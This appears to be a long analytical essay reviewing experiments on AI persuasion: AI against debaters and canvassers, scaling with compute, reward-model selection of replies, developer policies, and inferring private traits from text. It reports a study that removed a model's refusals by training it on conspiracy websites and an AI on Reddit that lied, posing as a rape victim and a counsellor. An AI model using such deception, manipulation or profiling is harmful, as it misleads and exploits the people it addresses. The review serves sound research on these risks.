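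One plausible reason personal data adds little is that the same fact can persuade very different people. Suppose a road charge in another city halved journey times. That would give a nurse of 30 and a plumber of 60 who oppose a similar charge the same reason to reconsider, and neither is likely to have known it. A model that has thousands of such facts and chooses well among them can persuade strangers, and learning their ages won't give it better facts.

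Variation between people also limits what tailoring can add. Imagine ten messages that work equally well on average, although each person responds to some better than others. If those differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a persuader who knew exactly which message suited each person would gain about 3.1 points over one who chose at random. If the standard deviation is half a point, perfect knowledge adds less than 0.8. Real data are imperfect and would add less in both cases. (The calculation doesn't cover data that let a model write a new and better message, such as the person's actual reason for objecting.)

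The results for political adverts suggest the variation is small, and Coppock and his co-authors conclude that campaigns should think carefully before paying for expensive targeting. But they compared large groups, and a group average can hide individuals who react in opposite ways. They also didn't measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, because they spent their budget on many short surveys instead of fewer long ones.

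Kalla and Broockman's exceptions are awkward for these sceptics, because each depended on knowing something about individual voters. In three cases, a campaign seemed to change votes close to a general election. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights asked voters for their views, then wrote only to those who shared its position, telling them that the Republican senator did not consistently do so. The letters moved votes by about 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America found from an experiment that a leaflet attacking the Republican governor won over black voters but appeared to put off white ones, so it removed many white voters from its list. The third case was its canvassing in Ohio's presidential race, where it again used an earlier experiment to choose whom to visit. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this kind of targeting produced 5.6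 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition.

A sceptic can say that this knowledge helped campaigns choose whom to approach, which doesn't show that rewriting the message for each person helps. Kalla and Broockman also warn that the three results could be flukes, and they doubt that ordinary "big data" can identify the right voters. They think the Oregon method can't be used widely because most voters won't answer a survey. That may be less of an obstacle for a company whose assistant people already confide in, since many of them will have mentioned their views on abortion without being surveyed.

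## Whether AI already persuades better than skilled people

In 2024, Mercier agreed that AI persuasion would level off not far above the most charismatic humans. There was little evidence to test this claim at the time, because most studies had compared AI with ordinary people. Hackenburg and Ibrahim pointed out that in earlier research on political issues, crowd workers wrote the human messages, which could be of poor quality.

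Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against stronger human persuaders, and their results are the best evidence so far on this question. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments used ten statements about British policy that each acknowledged a drawback. One was that Britain should raise the state pension age even if more people in demanding jobs have to work into their late sixties. Participants typed back and forth with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell them which it was.

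### AI's lead over each group

The AI side consisted of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table shows, in percentage points, each human group's effect relative to the control group and AI's lead over that human group.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
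| Best performers in the crowd workers' tournament | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, 8 more hours of paid preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

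Every group except the ordinary crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and the tournament's best performers also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did compared with AI. The debaters chose the ten issues, picking those they expected to argue best.

The tournament's best performers and the debaters did much better than ordinary crowd workers, so skill evidently helps with the task. But the debaters' advantage over crowd workers was 3.6 points, less than AI's advantage over the debaters. The canvassers' result is a poor guide to how well they persuade people at the door, because they had to type and argue about subjects someone else had picked.

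The coaching was meant to help the debaters learn from the AI that had beaten them, as board game players have done. In two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

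An average could hide a few people who beat the AI, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters, compared with the AI's average of 13.9. The researchers estimated that another persuader drawn from any of these groups would have less than a one in a thousand chance of beating the AI.

This is weaker evidence about exceptional people than it seems, because each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for initial ratings, an average over 18 conversations has a standard error of about 3.5 points, nearly as large as AI's lead. To reduce this noise, the method pulls each debater's estimate towards their group's average, which would also make an exceptional debater look more ordinary. When the researchers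 removed this adjustment, three estimates were above AI's by a nominally significant margin, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The data therefore contain no sign of a person who persuades better than AI, but 18 conversations per debater could easily have been too few to reveal one.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly. Over six replies, that is roughly 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from a debater.

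To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aim for an average of 51 words. The delay was easy to impose, but the models kept missing the word count, some by writing too much and others too little. Each day the researchers therefore gave every model a new target, calculated from its average so far and the share *p* of the planned conversations it had already completed:

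*today's target = (51 − p × average so far) ÷ (1 − p)*

A model that had averaged 60 words halfway through would get a target of (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its final average down to 51.

Under these restrictions, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). At the same length and pace, AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and it was more persuasive when it could write much more in the same time.

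Speed is still an ability, but it gives a larger advantage in some settings than in others. A debater speaking for half of a 14-minute conversation, at an ordinary 150 words a minute, would say about 1,050 words. An AI that speaks has to keep to a pace its listener can follow, so it would probably lose much of its lead in a spoken conversation. This is an inference, because these experiments didn't include speech.

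The chat software also slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in text written by AI, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign could prepare good answers to common objections and paste them in. The experiment shows that AI beats people who compose every message on the spot, but its lead over a well-organised texting campaign might be smaller.

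### Claim density

The researchers think the extra words matter because they carry facts. They used software to pick out each factual claim in the conversations and check it by searching the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made 12.

Across the groups of humans and AI models, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic: an increase from 5 claims to 10 was associated with about the same gain as an increase from 20 to 40. Once the researchers controlled for claim density, AI and humans did not differ significantly in a statistical sense. The changes in people's ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each, but ratings of how well it understood them fell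 by only about 7. People also found the slower AI more human.

Facts are unlikely to explain everything, though. The percentages in the paper imply that the coached debaters made roughly 4.6 claims per conversation. The slowed AI made well over twice as many in messages of about the same length, yet it only tied with them. If facts were all that mattered, the AI should have won, so the debaters must have done something else well, perhaps choosing the claim that answered the other person's actual worry. The 89% also describes the averages of a few groups, which differed in much besides their facts. Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims in each conversation while holding everything else fixed.

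Inaccurate claims seem to persuade about as well as accurate ones. *Language models are persuasive* (2025), by the psychologist Tom Stafford, reports that the British experiments of 2025 found no relationship between the accuracy of a model's claims and its persuasive effect. Telling a model to persuade regardless of the truth didn't make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A listener who can't check 37 claims in 14 minutes mostly has to judge them by whether they sound plausible.

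Stafford nevertheless took the 2025 results as good news. He argued that AI persuades as people always have, by giving evidence and making arguments, and that it does nothing "superhuman". The expert experiments support his account of how AI persuades. But his claim that it does nothing "superhuman" now needs qualifying, because AI can give evidence and make arguments faster than any person can, and by doing so it beat people who had trained for years.

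### What the AI knew about its listeners

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in their earlier research. In their published method, they don't mention giving it any profile of the person, such as their age, party, personality or reasons for their opinion. Both the AI and the human debaters could adapt to what people typed. So AI appears to have beaten skilled humans without the personal knowledge that Amodei and Hinton expect to make it so powerful.

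No group in the experiment had personal data, so the result can't show whether a profile would have increased AI's lead. But if AI already out-persuades experts, personal data isn't needed to explain why. The result fits Altman's 2023 forecast, in which he didn't mention knowing individuals, better than it fits Amodei's.

The experiments also didn't test human persuaders who know the listener. The researchers acknowledge that an advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

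### Persuading people to give money

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a task that suited the humans better. They were canvassers from a British firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments and was told to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

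Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more on average, and those who talked with the AI gave 17.2 pence more. The difference of 10.8 pence has a confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1. The AI persuaded more people to give and also raised the average gift among those who gave.

The researchers describe the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, which is correct for the averages but very imprecise, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. The ratio would be much lower than three if the true figure were near the top of that range, and enormous if it were near the bottom. The difference in pence is a better summary than the ratio.

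The stakes were also tiny. Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The canvassers' real donors had given an average of about £36.50 each of their own money, whereas the participants were deciding what to do with a pound the researchers had just given them. A canvasser who asks a stranger for £36.50 has to earn their trust, which is probably where experience helps most. The experiment does show that AI's advantage can extend to behaviour, at least when acting costs little and happens straight away. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus months later, they could no longer detect an effect.

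### AI against people paid to win a quiz

An earlier experiment tested persuasion on people who were paid for correct answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 888 people online to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 to act as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders had argued for.

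Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the humans' advice 59.9% of the time. Those percentages include answers that people would have chosen anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of influence. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right.

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
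| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude's truthful advice helped people more than the humans' did, and its false advice did more damage. The truth still gave a persuader an advantage, as Mercier's theory predicts. Claude's truthful advice eliminated about 41% of the errors people would have made alone, while its false advice spoiled about 22% of the answers they would have got right. The false advice changed accuracy by more points, lowering it by 15.1 where truthful advice raised it by 12.2, but people who got 70% right alone had much further to fall than to rise.

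People also became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Its lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had seen through one of these attempts, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Seeing through a human made no measurable difference. An assistant that deceived its user every day might therefore lose its influence quickly, if the user could tell. People often could tell in a quiz about trivia and illusions, but someone arguing about pensions usually has no right answer to check against.

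Not every model had Claude's advantage over these humans. In a follow-up, quiz takers followed DeepSeek v3's advice 62.6% of the time, which was not significantly more than the 59.3% for humans on the same kinds of question. DeepSeek was more persuasive than the humans when arguing for wrong answers, however. The comparison is rough because the human figures came from the first study.

Liu and colleagues searched the chats for the cause of Claude's success. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, so the AI again supplied far more text. The use of absolute words such as "completely" and "totally" predicted success most consistently, but DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and was less persuasive.

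### Why older comparisons found no difference

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined the seven studies they found that had compared AI directly with humans up to May 2025. The studies included an earlier version of the quiz study and together had 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results are now out of date.

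On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point in AI's favour, with an interval from about −1 to 2. The results varied a lot around this average, and chance could explain only about a quarter of the variation.

AI may have gone from parity to a clear lead over experts partly because models improved, but the format of the contests could also explain much of the change. In seven of the 12 comparisons, the AI and the humans each wrote a single message. An AI that can write only one short text can't make use of its speed, and the experiment with slowed-down AI suggests that the result would then be parity.

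Hölbling and colleagues found some support for this. When they considered the format, subject and model together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages by about half a standard deviation. But they were estimating the effects of several factors from only 12 comparisons, and they warn that the calculation may be fitting noise. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 and its variants, which is hard to believe.

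Only one of the seven studies gave the AI information about the people it was trying to persuade, and only in one of its two comparisons. Nearly everything known about how AI compares with human persuaders therefore concerns AI that had no such information. Akbulut and colleagues observe that research on AI persuasion has also concentrated on public policy and on people in the United States and Britain.

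### A lower estimate from a wider definition

Linch accepts that AI persuades better than experts in laboratory studies, but estimates that its persuasive ability is between the median person's and the median professional's. His broad definition of persuasion partly explains the gap between his estimate and the laboratory results, because few of the skills it covers have been fairly tested.

He also gives more weight to what he sees in the world than to experiments. If AI were generally as persuasive as a professional, he would expect it to have more reach and more visible effects. This is reasonable evidence about what AI is achieving, but weaker evidence about what it could do. AI companies might have good commercial reasons not to let their assistants campaign, and an AI that nobody uses to persuade people will have no visible effects, however good it is. On the other hand, someone who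 can persuade only people paid to sit through a 14-minute conversation lacks a large part of a salesman's skill.

Linch suspects that experiments understate what models can do. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written for such discussions, GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich later used the same model on the live forum without telling anyone there, and it reached the 98th percentile of real users. The two percentiles measure different things, since the first comes from ratings and the second from success in changing minds. The AI on the live forum also lied freely, posing in one case as a victim of rape and in another as a trauma counsellor. Honest experiments don't test what a dishonest persuader, human or machine, could achieve.

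Jack Clark draws a much stronger conclusion from the same evidence. He co-founded Anthropic, whose models were the strongest persuaders in the expert experiments. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) calls the results "definitive" and writes that AI is now better than humans at persuasion by text. That is compatible with Linch's estimate, which covers the whole range of human influence. In the first version of their paper, the researchers claimed victory over "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit", but in a later revision they limit the claim to text-based conversation with the experts they tested.

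The paper's caution about other media is justified, but there isn't much reason to think that people would easily persuade better than AI in them. The paper cites studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which skilful listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

### Whether persuasion came first

Altman forecast that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general intelligence, so judging the forecast requires a definition of the latter. Clark quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who define superintelligence as a system that outperforms "large human-expert collectives on virtually all tasks" and write about it as something still to come. By that definition, Altman was right about one kind of persuasion, because AI has surpassed expert humans in typed conversations with strangers about policy or a small donation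 before reaching general superintelligence.

The order is less impressive than it sounds, because by this definition persuasion could hardly have come second, and the same is true of many other skills. The prediction would be more informative if persuasion had come early compared with other individual skills. A commenter on the LessWrong page *slightly super persuasion will do* guessed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution has shaped the human mind to persuade other people but not to prove theorems. He admitted that chatbots' early successes made him doubt this. The tie between debaters and slowed-down AI gives his argument some support. When AI had to write at a human pace, it was no better at persuading people than the best humans, and its lead came from writing quickly, which evolution never selected for.

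The two halves of Altman's prediction are also held to different standards. DeepMind's definition requires AI to outperform large groups of experts, whereas the debaters and canvassers competed one at a time. No experiment has come close to testing whether AI can meet the same standard in persuasion, which would require it to beat a whole campaign organisation, with its pollsters, writers, volunteers and local contacts, at persuading the same population.

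Altman's "well before" can't be judged until general superintelligence exists. According to Clark, the DeepMind researchers think the possibility of reaching it within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed". If it took that long, the expert experiments would have preceded it by many years and Altman's forecast would look very good, but if it arrived in 2028, AI would have beaten the debaters only two or three years earlier.

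## Whether more capable models keep becoming more persuasive

Researchers have mostly studied whether more capable models are more persuasive by testing models of different sizes. They measure size by the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) or by the computation used to train it. Size is only a rough proxy for capability, but larger models do better on many tasks.

### Single messages from 24 models

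The first large test suggested that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in April and May 2024 with 25,982 American adults. Some read a message of 150 to 250 words by one of 24 models, others read one by human researchers, and a control group read nothing. The models, all now obsolete, ranged from one with 70 million parameters to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were then among the best available.

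A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points, but much of this came from the poor performance of the smallest models. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion. The best-fitting curve flattens out. On that curve, going from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion would add less than one point, and going to 30 trillion would add about 1.25.

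The researchers suggested a mundane explanation for the flattening. Small models often wrote garbled text, strayed off topic or argued for the wrong side. After the researchers adjusted for these failures, larger models had no significant advantage. The best models already scored perfectly on these basics, so they could not improve on them further. The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive.

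In the preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for single messages. The models they studied had not been trained to persuade, and they warned that models trained for the task might exceed that ceiling.

### Conversations with larger models

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that possibility in their British experiments of 2025, published as a preprint in July and in *Science* in December. They also used conversations instead of single messages and covered 707 political issues. They first measured how persuasive 17 models were without special training in persuasion. The largest model had used tens of thousands of times as much training compute as the smallest.

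| Models | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models that the researchers trained to chat in the same way | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models as their developers trained them | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row best isolates the effect of size, because its models all had the same post-training. The third row's interval includes both zero and 1.59, so it neither establishes a trend nor rules one out. But the slopes in the second and third rows differ significantly, so something other than size affected the developers' models.

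Post-training probably explains why some models were more persuasive than larger ones. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, which by outside estimates used more than five times as much compute, moved it by 10.5, and xAI's Grok 3, with about 12 times as much, moved it by 9.1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the newer one, moved it by only 8.6. In a direct comparison, the newer version beat the older one by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain that much from size alone.

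OpenAI has not said it was trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive, and the experiment can't show which change in training had this effect. Developers may make a model considerably more persuasive without meaning to.

### How a reward model chooses replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the conversations that had changed people's minds more than expected. This made the models only 0.3 points more persuasive, which was not statistically significant.

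The other method used a **reward model**, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. It worked like this:

1. The researchers took 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how much the person's rating had changed.
2. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, then after the second, and so on, to create many unfinished conversations with known endings.
3. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read an unfinished conversation and predict how much it would eventually persuade the person. It also had to predict things like the person's next reply, which discouraged it from simply memorising the examples.
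4. In a new conversation, each time the person typed something, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
5. The reward model scored every candidate, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

The persuading model doesn't change. Suppose someone writes that a road charge would be unfair to night-shift nurses. One candidate reply might cite pollution figures, another might dismiss the objection, and a third might describe an exemption for hospital staff. If earlier conversations went better when the AI answered the objection, the reward model should choose the third.

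How much this helps depends on the candidates being different and on the reward model being able to tell which is best. If their true effects follow a bell curve, the average gain from each choice is

*gain = m × r × s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' effects, *r* is the correlation between the reward model's scores and those effects, and *m* is about 1.63 for the best of 12 candidates. With invented values of *s* = 0.5 points and *r* = 0.3, each choice gains about 0.24 points, or 1.7 points over seven replies if the gains add up. Writing more candidates helps surprisingly little. With 20, *m* rises only to 1.87.

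The reward model added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for the open models, but only 0.6 to an average of 9.8 for the developers' own models. The researchers suggest that the candidate replies from the developers' models are more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose between and make *s* smaller in the formula.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose replies for Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly equal to that of the older GPT-4o. They conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive AI. That may be true, but the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's commercial service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone working alone with a laptop would need substitutes for both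 the reward model and the conversations.

The experiment supports the feedback premise in the case for superhuman persuasion, since a model became more persuasive with the help of results from earlier conversations. Barnes imagined 30 million conversations, more than 500 times as many as the researchers used, and nobody has shown how much more persuasive a model would become with that much data. The reward model could choose only among replies written under the same instructions, so the researchers think a version free to choose between strategies would do better.

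### Asking the model for facts

Changing a model's instructions costs almost nothing and had about as large an effect. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.3 points. A prompt to rely on facts and evidence, especially facts the person was unlikely to know, produced 10.6 points, the largest effect of the eight. Prompts for deep canvassing and for appealing to the person's moral values did worse than the basic one. This could be because people don't feel that an AI really listens to them.

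Across the prompts, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a 0.3-point gain in persuasion. More claims also meant more errors. The facts prompt raised the newer GPT-4o's claims from fewer than 10 per conversation to over 25, but lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were more accurate, but GPT-4.5 was less accurate than the much older GPT-3.5.

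Combining the most effective methods gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. (Giving the model personal data contributed little, adding about 0.4 points on average.)

### Extending the line

The researchers put the effect of the best models of 2025 at 10.6 points. If the trend across all models continues, a larger model's effect will be

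*effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ 2025 compute)*

Ten times the compute gives 12.2 points and a hundred times gives 13.8. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need 6.3 tenfold increases to add 10 points, or about 2 million times as much compute. If compute grew tenfold every two years, that would take more than 12 years. At the top of the slope's uncertainty interval, the developer would need about 50,000 times as much compute, and at the bottom about 2 billion times.

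This counts against the expectation that model size alone will produce overwhelming persuasion, but the line could prove too high or too low.

It could overestimate the gains because the rating scale ends at 100. If half of a group starts at 30 and half at 90, the opponents can gain at most 70 points each and the supporters 10, so the average effect can't exceed 40. Once the supporters reach 100, the average grows only half as fast as the effect on opponents. Measured averages are still well below such a limit, but people who already strongly agree have little room to move. People may also have psychological limits like those Mercier describes, and their reading speed limits how many claims they can take in. In the 2026 contests with experts, the AI wrote about 1,760 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. At 240 words a minute, a person who did nothing but read could get through about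 3,400 in that time. A better model therefore couldn't keep doubling the number of claims and would have to choose better ones.

The line could also underestimate how persuasive models will become. It counts only the compute used in a model's main training, so it misses improvements from post-training, which Hackenburg and colleagues expect to produce most future gains. The conversations they measured averaged nine minutes, which is too short to reveal any advantage a very capable model might have in planning a conversation over several weeks or remembering what worked last time.

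The newest models seem to score higher. The six in the 2026 expert experiments averaged 13.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o in 2025. But the 2026 conversations were longer and covered only ten issues, and all the models had instructions to use facts, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from better models.

### Newer models compared directly

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The models argued about either a $15 minimum wage or whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The study measured the percentage of people who took the model's side, so its figures aren't comparable with average shifts on the British scale.

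In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side relative to the control group, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error are wide, but Claude also came first and Grok roughly last in the earlier experiment. xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a very hard academic exam, so a high exam score evidently doesn't guarantee persuasiveness.

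Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They point out that an earlier study using Claude 3.5 found no significant difference between AI and campaign adverts, whereas their newer models beat an advert on immigration by 20.3 points to 13.5. Their own two experiments offer another check. Three of the developers had released newer models by the second one, but Grok 4 took part in both, so it can serve as a yardstick. These are the other models' leads over it on the minimum wage, in percentage points:

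| Developer | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.2 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google | 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2.9 (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | −1.0 (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 (GPT-5) |

All three developers' models improved on Grok 4, by an average of 3 points. This fits the conclusion, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The task also changed between August, when the models argued only against raising the minimum wage, and November, when they argued against whatever the participant already believed.

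Chen and colleagues also tried the facts prompt from the British experiments, and it gave no overall advantage. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A method that worked well on early-2025 models may fail on later ones, perhaps because the later models already argue well without it.

In the transcripts, citing sources and numbers had no significant association with persuasion. The strongest association was with urging people to act, for example by signing a petition. That doesn't show that calls to action persuade people, because a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind. But the results raise doubts about whether including many facts is the best strategy for every model.

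### Another attempt to train a persuader

In a small study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the British experiments about which kind of training works. They began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write more persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of arguments for the same claim so that it writes more like the one that persuaded people better.

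Researchers tested the resulting texts on 835 Americans. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model, and preference optimization added only 0.03. In the British experiments, by contrast, training models to imitate persuasive examples added almost nothing, but training them on measured persuasion worked.

The models' different starting points could explain the first difference. Training on conspiracy websites may have made the model worse at arguing, and good examples would then have repaired the damage, whereas the British models could already argue competently. The result for preference optimization is only weak evidence against an effect, because with about 167 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. The study may also have been poor at detecting persuasion,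 since GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, while much larger experiments have found that texts by similar models do persuade.

### What developers test and restrict

Developers know the most about how their own post-training affects persuasiveness, and some have run tests. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Anthropic's models became more persuasive as they became more capable. Claude 3's arguments were nearly as effective as those written by people, while those of the smaller Claude Instant 1.2 were much less effective. Anthropic published the data from this safety test, and Dalmiere and colleagues used the arguments in it to train their persuader.

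OpenAI's comparison of its models with Reddit users can show when AI becomes as persuasive as people, but not how far it surpasses them. A model at the 99th percentile could double its persuasive effect and rise by at most one percentile.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, originally included persuasion as a tracked risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would deal with the problem through other measures, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm.

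OpenAI relies on catching misuse, which does little about a model that becomes more persuasive by accident, as GPT-4o may have done. DeepMind's threshold addresses the capability itself, but it will be difficult to tell whether a model has crossed it. Counting manipulative cues won't be enough, since Akbulut and colleagues found that they don't reliably indicate a model's influence. Neither company's rules apply to open models that other people download and modify, like the small Llama model that caught up with GPT-4o.

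## How much models can infer about a person from ordinary text

The forecasters' first premise is that AI can learn a great deal about each person. People tell chatbots much of this themselves, and a model has to infer the rest. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, mostly about work, education, habits and mood. Political views made up only 1.5% of this information, or about five messages in a history of 1,000.

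### How clues add up

Language models learn from huge amounts of text which words go with which places, jobs and ages. Suppose someone posts: "Handover ran late, so I missed the tram, and my eldest has her first GCSE on Monday." In this invented example, a model could reason as follows:

- **GCSE:** pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take these exams at about 16. The writer probably lives there and has a child of that age, so an age between 38 and 55 is likely.
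- **Tram:** few cities in those countries have trams. Manchester has the largest network, so it is a sensible first guess.
- **Handover:** shift workers use this word for briefing whoever takes over. Many are nurses, but some are police officers or care workers.
- **Income:** the post doesn't mention money, but nurses' pay scales are public.

The guess about income depends on the guess about the job. If there is a 60% chance that the writer is a nurse, and pay scales give the right income band for 80% of nurses, the chance that both guesses are right is only 48%. More posts would help, since a complaint about a particular hospital's car park, for example, could settle both the job and the city.

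### What Facebook likes gave away

Researchers could infer personal traits from online behavior long before chatbots. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who shared their Facebook likes, an average of 170 each. Using data from nine-tenths of the volunteers, a statistical model learned which likes went with a trait. It then predicted that trait in the rest.

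For traits with two options, the researchers gave the model one person from each group and measured how often it could tell which was which. Guessing would be right half the time. The model was right for 95% of pairs of black and white Americans, 93% of men and women, 88% of gay and straight men, and 85% of Democrats and Republicans. It was right only 60% of the time about which person's parents had separated before that person was 21. Few of the clues were obvious. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, and liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

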